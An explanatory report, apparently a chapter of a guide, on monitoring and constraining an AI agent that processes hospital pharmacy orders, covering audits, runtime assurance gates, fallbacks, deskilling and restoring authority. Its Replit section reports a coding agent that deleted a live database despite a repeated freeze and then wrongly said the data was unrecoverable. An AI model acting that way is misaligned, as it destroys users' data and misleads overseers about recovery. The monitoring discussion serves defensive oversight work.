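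Software can also watch an agent during a single case. In *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a language model checked every two steps whether an agent was repeating itself, losing track of its task or getting stuck, and gave it advice if so. This reduced repetition by 52–62% on tasks prone to loops and added about 11% to the computing work. On more structured tasks it made no difference or did harm. A second version detected trouble from the agent's internal calculations, but the researchers trained it on only 35 examples, and a hospital that rents a model usually can't see those calculations. The study was small and used small models, so for now a limit on the number of steps per order is a more dependable safeguard against loops.

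### What NIST found missing

Monitoring covers more than error rates. Rao and colleagues divided the field into six categories, based on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The table applies these categories to the pharmacy and lists some of the main gaps and barriers the researchers found.

| Category | Question for the pharmacy | Gap or barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the doses and files still right? | Missing ground truth, few agreed baselines and thresholds, and drift that is hard to detect |
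| Operations | Do the agent and its tools respond on time? | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | How do pharmacists and ward staff use the agent? | Too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Can somebody manipulate or misuse the agent? | Systems that may behave differently when they are monitored |
| Compliance | Does its use follow the law and hospital policy? | Complex and changing rules |
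| Large-scale impacts | What does widespread use do to patients and staff? | No settled measures of benefit, and harms too spread out for incident reports |

Some problems affect all six categories. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring methods, better sharing of information about incidents, and more staff who understand AI. Cost was another barrier, particularly for agents that carry out long tasks.

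Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of passages in the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected them. The pharmacy, for example, can calculate a CUSUM's detection delay to within a few days, but nobody can tell it how quickly its pharmacists will stop checking the agent's files.

The report surveys problems rather than setting requirements, and it leaves open how often an organisation should monitor its systems and which events should trigger a new evaluation. For error rates, the hospital can base its audit rate on how much harm it will tolerate. If it will tolerate at most 70 extra wrong orders before an alarm, and a doubled error rate causes four extra a day, it has about 17 days to detect the change, which requires 20 audits a day.

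### A monitoring plan for the pharmacy

The plan below takes a pharmacist about two hours a day for 20 six-minute audits, plus the time to investigate alarms. Software does the rest. The plan assumes that the agent normally gets 2% of orders wrong, both overall and among high-risk orders, and gets one substitution in 1,000 wrong.

| What the pharmacy watches | Smallest change it is designed to detect | Average delay | False alarms |
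|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 high-risk orders a day, audited | Errors rise from 2% to 10% | 10 days | Every 250 days |
| 16 other orders a day, audited at random | Errors rise from 2% to 4% | 21 days | Every 310 days |
| The substitutions among those 16, about 11 a day | Errors rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 19 days | Every 500 days |
| 50 high-risk test cases, rerun each night | Failures rise from 2% to 10% | 2 nights | Every 310 nights |
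| Whether the agent looks up the source of each weight | Skipped lookups rise from 5% to 40% | 3 days | Every 250 days at most |
| An AI judge on all 200 orders, with anchors | Errors rise from 2% to 4% | 10 days | Every 250 days |

Two errors within 250 audited substitutions trigger an alarm, as do five or more failures out of 50 nightly tests. The test figures assume that failures occur at random, but an agent that repeats its mistakes may fail the same case every night. The pharmacy should therefore also investigate any test that the agent fails two nights in a row after always passing it before.

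With six detectors, the pharmacy should expect a false alarm about every seven weeks, which is manageable if somebody has time to investigate. Adding ten more detectors of the same kind would increase the rate to one every two or three weeks, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

The nightly tests are the fastest way to detect a fault on high-risk orders, but only if the test set contains that kind of order. They are also the only protection for rare orders such as the five-times-strength insulin, which the hospital receives once or twice a year. Live audits might not include a wrong order of that type for years.

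The plan cannot quickly detect a doubling of errors among high-risk orders, from 2% to 4%. Even if all four high-risk orders were audited every day, a detector tuned to that change, with one false alarm every 5,000 orders, would take about 84 days. By then the agent would have written about 13 wrong high-risk files, seven more than at the 2% rate.

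## What should happen to the agent's authority when evidence fails or runs out?

When one of the pharmacy's six detectors raises an alarm, something has probably changed, and the hospital has to decide what the agent may do while somebody investigates. A sensible rule is that the agent keeps an authority level only as long as current evidence supports it. The hospital can then lower that level without first proving that the agent is at fault.

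The rule applies to single orders as well as to the whole deployment. On a single order, the evidence fails if the patient's weight is three weeks old, or if the order needs approval and no pharmacist is free. For the whole deployment, it fails if the error rate rises or the supplier replaces the model without notice. The new model may be better, but the hospital's 3,000 graded substitutions are evidence only about the old one. If evidence stops arriving because the nightly tests don't run and nobody can restart them, the hospital should act as if the agent had failed them.

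### From a retry to a full stop

| Response | When it fits | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The missing fact may still arrive | The agent asks for the kidney result again, up to a set number of times |
| Pass to a person | Retries have failed, or the rules don't settle the case | A pharmacist gets the order and everything the agent has found |
| Hold | No qualified person is free yet | The order waits, with a deadline and a named pharmacist responsible for it |
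| Reduce the authority level | An alarm concerns one class of order | Tablet substitutions need a pharmacist's approval again |
| Return to an earlier version | The fault began with a change to the agent | The pharmacy reinstalls the previous prompt, tools and model |
| Stop | The possible harm is serious and nobody knows its extent | Pharmacists handle every stopped order |

The hospital doesn't have to try these responses in order. If the agent releases an insulin order without permission, the duty pharmacist should stop the agent immediately. But the monitoring plan produces a false alarm about every seven weeks, so the usual response to an alarm has to be one the pharmacy can manage even when the alarm is false. Requiring approval for all 140 daily substitutions, at two minutes each, takes 4 hours and 40 minutes of a pharmacist's time per day.

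Returning to an earlier version helps only if the fault came with a newer one. It wouldn't help after the hospital took over a kidney unit, and it isn't possible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. It also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Under the plan, it takes about 19 days to detect a rise in wrong substitutions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. By then the agent has made about 2,660 substitutions, some 27 of them wrong, and patients have swallowed many of the tablets. Somebody has to list the orders that the faulty version handled and find the patients who are still taking the wrong medicine.

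### The Runtime Assurance Contract

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a formal version of this rule called a Runtime Assurance Contract. The contract is a policy, precise enough for software to apply, that states what evidence an agent needs before a consequential action and what must happen if that evidence is missing. It centres on hard gates, and the table applies the paper's minimum set of six to the enoxaparin order.

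| Gate | Question for the enoxaparin order |
|---|---|
| Bounds | Does the agent's authority cover this change, or has a pharmacist approved it? |
| Context | Are the weight and the kidney result recent, and is it clear where they came from? |
| Evidence | Is the record of the agent's steps complete? |
| Eligibility | Is this version of the agent cleared for high-risk orders? |
| Supervision | Can a qualified pharmacist review the file in time? |
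| Resolution | Has somebody resolved every earlier failure on this order? |

Each gate returns pass, fail or unknown, and an unknown blocks the action just as a failure does.

In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. The context gate fails, so the agent has to fetch the list again. Even with a fresh list, it can't place the order until a clinician with the right credentials has reviewed it. If no such clinician can respond within the declared limits, the order waits or the process stops, but the software never approves the order by default. Access permissions alone wouldn't have caught the outdated list, since the agent may have had permission for every tool it used.

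The supervision gate is stricter than a rule that a pharmacist must be on duty. Suppose it is 5.15 p.m., a patient's injection is due at 6, and 12 files are ahead of the patient's in the queue. At six minutes a file, the pharmacist would finish the patient's file at 6.33. The gate fails, and the hospital has to move the file forward or find somebody else.

An approval is also valid only for the data and versions that the reviewer saw. If a pharmacist approves 80 mg based on a weight of 80 kg, and a nurse then records 68 kg, the approval lapses before the agent can use it. Low confidence can reduce the agent's authority, but the agent can't skip a check because it is confident.

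### Gates compared with a weighted score

Many systems instead combine warning signs into a score. Each sign has a weight, and the software blocks the action when the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii takes an example from a supplier's documentation with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. Suppose the pharmacy assigned these weights, in order, to a guessed body weight, a missing kidney result and the lack of a free pharmacist. The agent could go ahead with a guessed body weight alone, which would score 0.45, or with a missing kidney result and no free pharmacist, which would score 0.55.

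Lowering the threshold to 0.25 solves the problem, because any single warning sign then blocks the action. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals that each occur alone in some case, a score makes the same decisions as a set of gates exactly when its threshold is no higher than its smallest weight. A score can therefore be as strict as gates, but it is easier to break by accident. If somebody later adds a fourth sign with a weight of 0.10 and leaves the threshold at 0.25, the new sign can't block the action by itself. Gates also record which condition failed, which can't be read from a total such as 0.55.

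Zabolotnii tested both rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to change a file. Half the cases were harmless. Of the faulty ones, 63 required blocking and 24 required human review. With the supplier's example settings, the score rule admitted 56 of the 63 cases that required blocking and all 24 that required review. The gates admitted none of the 63, but at first let through seven of the 24. Zabolotnii then changed the gates, and they handled every faulty case correctly. This is weak evidence because the rerun used the same cases. With the best settings, chosen afterwards, the score rule matched the gates on every case.

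A model from another supplier then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates' code. The gates and the tuned score both admitted the same 35 of the 79 faulty cases, because no detector flagged the fault. Some of the 35 were disputable, such as the 11 that contained dummy passwords the software ignores on purpose, but the gates should have caught 16 of them. In the pharmacy, if the software doesn't check who supplied a weight, the order with the guessed weight passes however the software combines its checks.

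These are synthetic tests by one author, and outsiders can't rerun the main one because the code for the gates is private. In another synthetic test, a separately written system with the same capabilities did exactly as well as the contract. The results support the logical point about scores, but they don't show that a hospital with such a contract would harm fewer patients.

### What a stop at midday costs

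Control engineers have long paired a complicated system with a simpler one they trust. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), an advanced controller runs a machine only while the machine stays within safe limits. If the machine is about to leave those limits, a simple, verified controller takes over. Zabolotnii counts Simplex among the contract's nearest predecessors.

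The fallback has to lead to a safe state, which is easier to find for some operations than for others. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles. The agent is allowed to reduce a vehicle's power, which people can reverse. If a check fails, it takes no action and calls a person. In the pharmacy, taking no action isn't safe, because a man with a clot in his lung is in danger while his order waits. The pharmacy has to fall back on its pharmacists, who can handle only a limited number of orders.

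Suppose 15 stopped orders an hour arrive between midday and 8 p.m., and five an hour during the rest of the day, which makes 200. While the agent is working, a pharmacist sees only the four or five an hour that aren't routine substitutions. If the hospital stops the agent at midday, all 15 go to the pharmacist, who can resolve ten an hour at six minutes each. The queue then grows by

15 − 10 = 5 orders an hour

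and reaches 40 by 8 p.m. An order that arrives then waits four hours. After 8 p.m. the queue shrinks by five an hour, so it lasts until 4 a.m., and only if somebody works on nothing else all night.

| Decision at midday | Pharmacist time needed per hour | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval for substitutions, at two minutes each | 48 minutes | None |
| Stop the agent, with one pharmacist | 90 minutes | 40 orders at 8 p.m. |
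| Stop the agent, with a second pharmacist from 2 p.m. | 90 minutes | 10 orders at 2 p.m., cleared by 4 p.m. |

The hospital should compare the queue that stopping the agent would create with the harm that stopping it would prevent. If the agent's error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, letting it continue until 8 p.m. adds two or three wrong orders. Requiring approval would catch some of them and delay almost nobody, so it is probably better than a full stop. If every substitution is wrong, the agent would release 84 wrong orders by then, and the hospital should stop it and accept the queue.

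Pharmacists should then handle the most urgent orders first. The 120 orders that arrive before 8 p.m. include two or three for high-risk medicines. If those go first, each waits only until the pharmacist finishes the current order, and the tablet substitutions wait slightly longer.

Treating unknowns as failures also takes staff time on ordinary days. If each of the six gates returns "unknown" for 1% of orders, independently of the others, about 6% of orders meet at least one unknown, which is 12 orders a day and about 70 minutes of a pharmacist's time. Zabolotnii acknowledges that such rules can harm patients by delaying care, and that some patients may get less access than others to scarce reviewers. The hospital can reduce the extra reviews by applying only the gates that matter to each order. A missing kidney result should block an enoxaparin order, but it needn't block substituting two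 250 mg tablets for one of 500 mg.

### Can the pharmacists still do the work?

The calculation assumes that pharmacists still need only six minutes per order and make no more mistakes than before. This assumption may be wrong if the agent has handled most orders for a year.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark suspected growths on the screen and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

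Before they began using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was six percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, showed no decline, but these were too rare for the study to detect a small decline.

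The study didn't assign doctors or periods at random, so other changes may explain the fall. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, argue that doctors may have redirected their attention to other parts of the examination. In reply, members of the original team called the study hypothesis-generating.

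A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which could be due to chance and a different mix of patients.

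Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. An agent stopping at midday in the pharmacy is closer to the Polish case, because pharmacists who relied on it in the morning have to work without it in the afternoon. The experienced Norwegians also had no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Neither study is strong evidence about calculating doses, which is a different skill from spotting a polyp, but together they give the hospital a reason to measure its pharmacists' unaided work.

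Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of work done with and without it. If the pharmacy sends one in ten stopped orders straight to a pharmacist, it can already use those orders for both. But with ten pharmacists, each would get a high-risk order only once every 25 days.

### The deletion of a database at Replit

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, had spent nine days using the agent to build an application. He had declared the freeze and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he restored it himself. Most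 of the details come from Lemkin, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

Several limits might have helped, but they differ in how much they would have contained.

| Limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| An instruction not to change anything | None, since the agent had this instruction and deleted the data anyway |
| A mode in which the agent can only plan | Prevents deletion while the mode is on, but not once the agent resumes building |
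| Human approval, enforced by software, for any deletion | Prevents it if the reviewer understands the request |
| A separate database for development | Keeps the agent's mistakes away from live data |
| A backup | Restores the data after the deletion |

The separate database would probably have contained the damage best, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions or a reviewer paying attention. SaaStr had assumed that its test and live data were separate. Replit introduced the separation after the incident, and its documentation now describes agent sessions as connected to the development database. The equivalent in the pharmacy is to test new versions on a copy of the ordering system and to block high-risk releases through access permissions, regardless of the prompt.

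The backup worked, but Lemkin nearly didn't use it because he believed the agent. The Stack quotes Replit's public documentation, which described how to restore a database. The hospital should therefore keep its recovery instructions where staff can find them without asking the agent. Backups must also go back to before the fault began. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, one of its plans keeps seven days of history for live databases. That is enough for a deletion noticed the same afternoon, but not for a gradual fault that takes 19 days to detect.

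### Restoring authority

The hospital should make the agent's authority harder to restore than to withdraw. A duty pharmacist can reduce it on a suspicion, but when 40 orders are waiting, everybody has a reason to believe that the problem is solved. Restoring that authority should require fresh evidence and the agreement of somebody who isn't responsible for the queue or the savings.

1. Somebody has found the cause and repaired it, or further audits have shown that the alarm was false.
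2. Pharmacists have traced the orders the agent handled while it was faulty and corrected those that still matter.
3. The test set includes the fault, and the repaired agent passes both the new test and the old ones.
4. The version about to run has enough evidence for the class of order and the authority level in question.
5. Enough pharmacists are available to take over again if the repair fails.

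The evidence for the fourth condition is the hardest to collect for high-risk orders. Suppose the alarm was for a rise in errors from 2% to 10%, and the hospital asks for one week without errors in shadow mode, which is 28 orders. An agent that still gets 10% wrong would pass about 5% of the time, but one that gets 4% wrong would pass 32% of the time. An agent with the usual 2% error rate would fail 43% of the time. If the agent could try again each week until it passed (optional stopping), one with a 10% error rate would have a 19% chance of passing within four weeks. The hospital therefore needs simulated orders as well.

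If nobody finds the cause of a failure, a clean retest is less reassuring because the fault could have disappeared only during the retest. Anthropic's compiler fault, for example, came and went with unrelated details of the software. While the cause is unknown, the agent should stay at a lower level of authority for the affected class of orders, where a pharmacist sees each order before it reaches the ward.

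Returning to an earlier version can be quicker. If the old version made 3,000 clean substitutions and the wards, data and tools haven't changed since, that evidence still applies, and the hospital mainly has to confirm that the old version is running. After a repair or a new model, the agent should regain authority one level at a time. Substitutions could need approval at first and go back to being audited afterward once the results justify it, while high-risk orders remain with the pharmacists.
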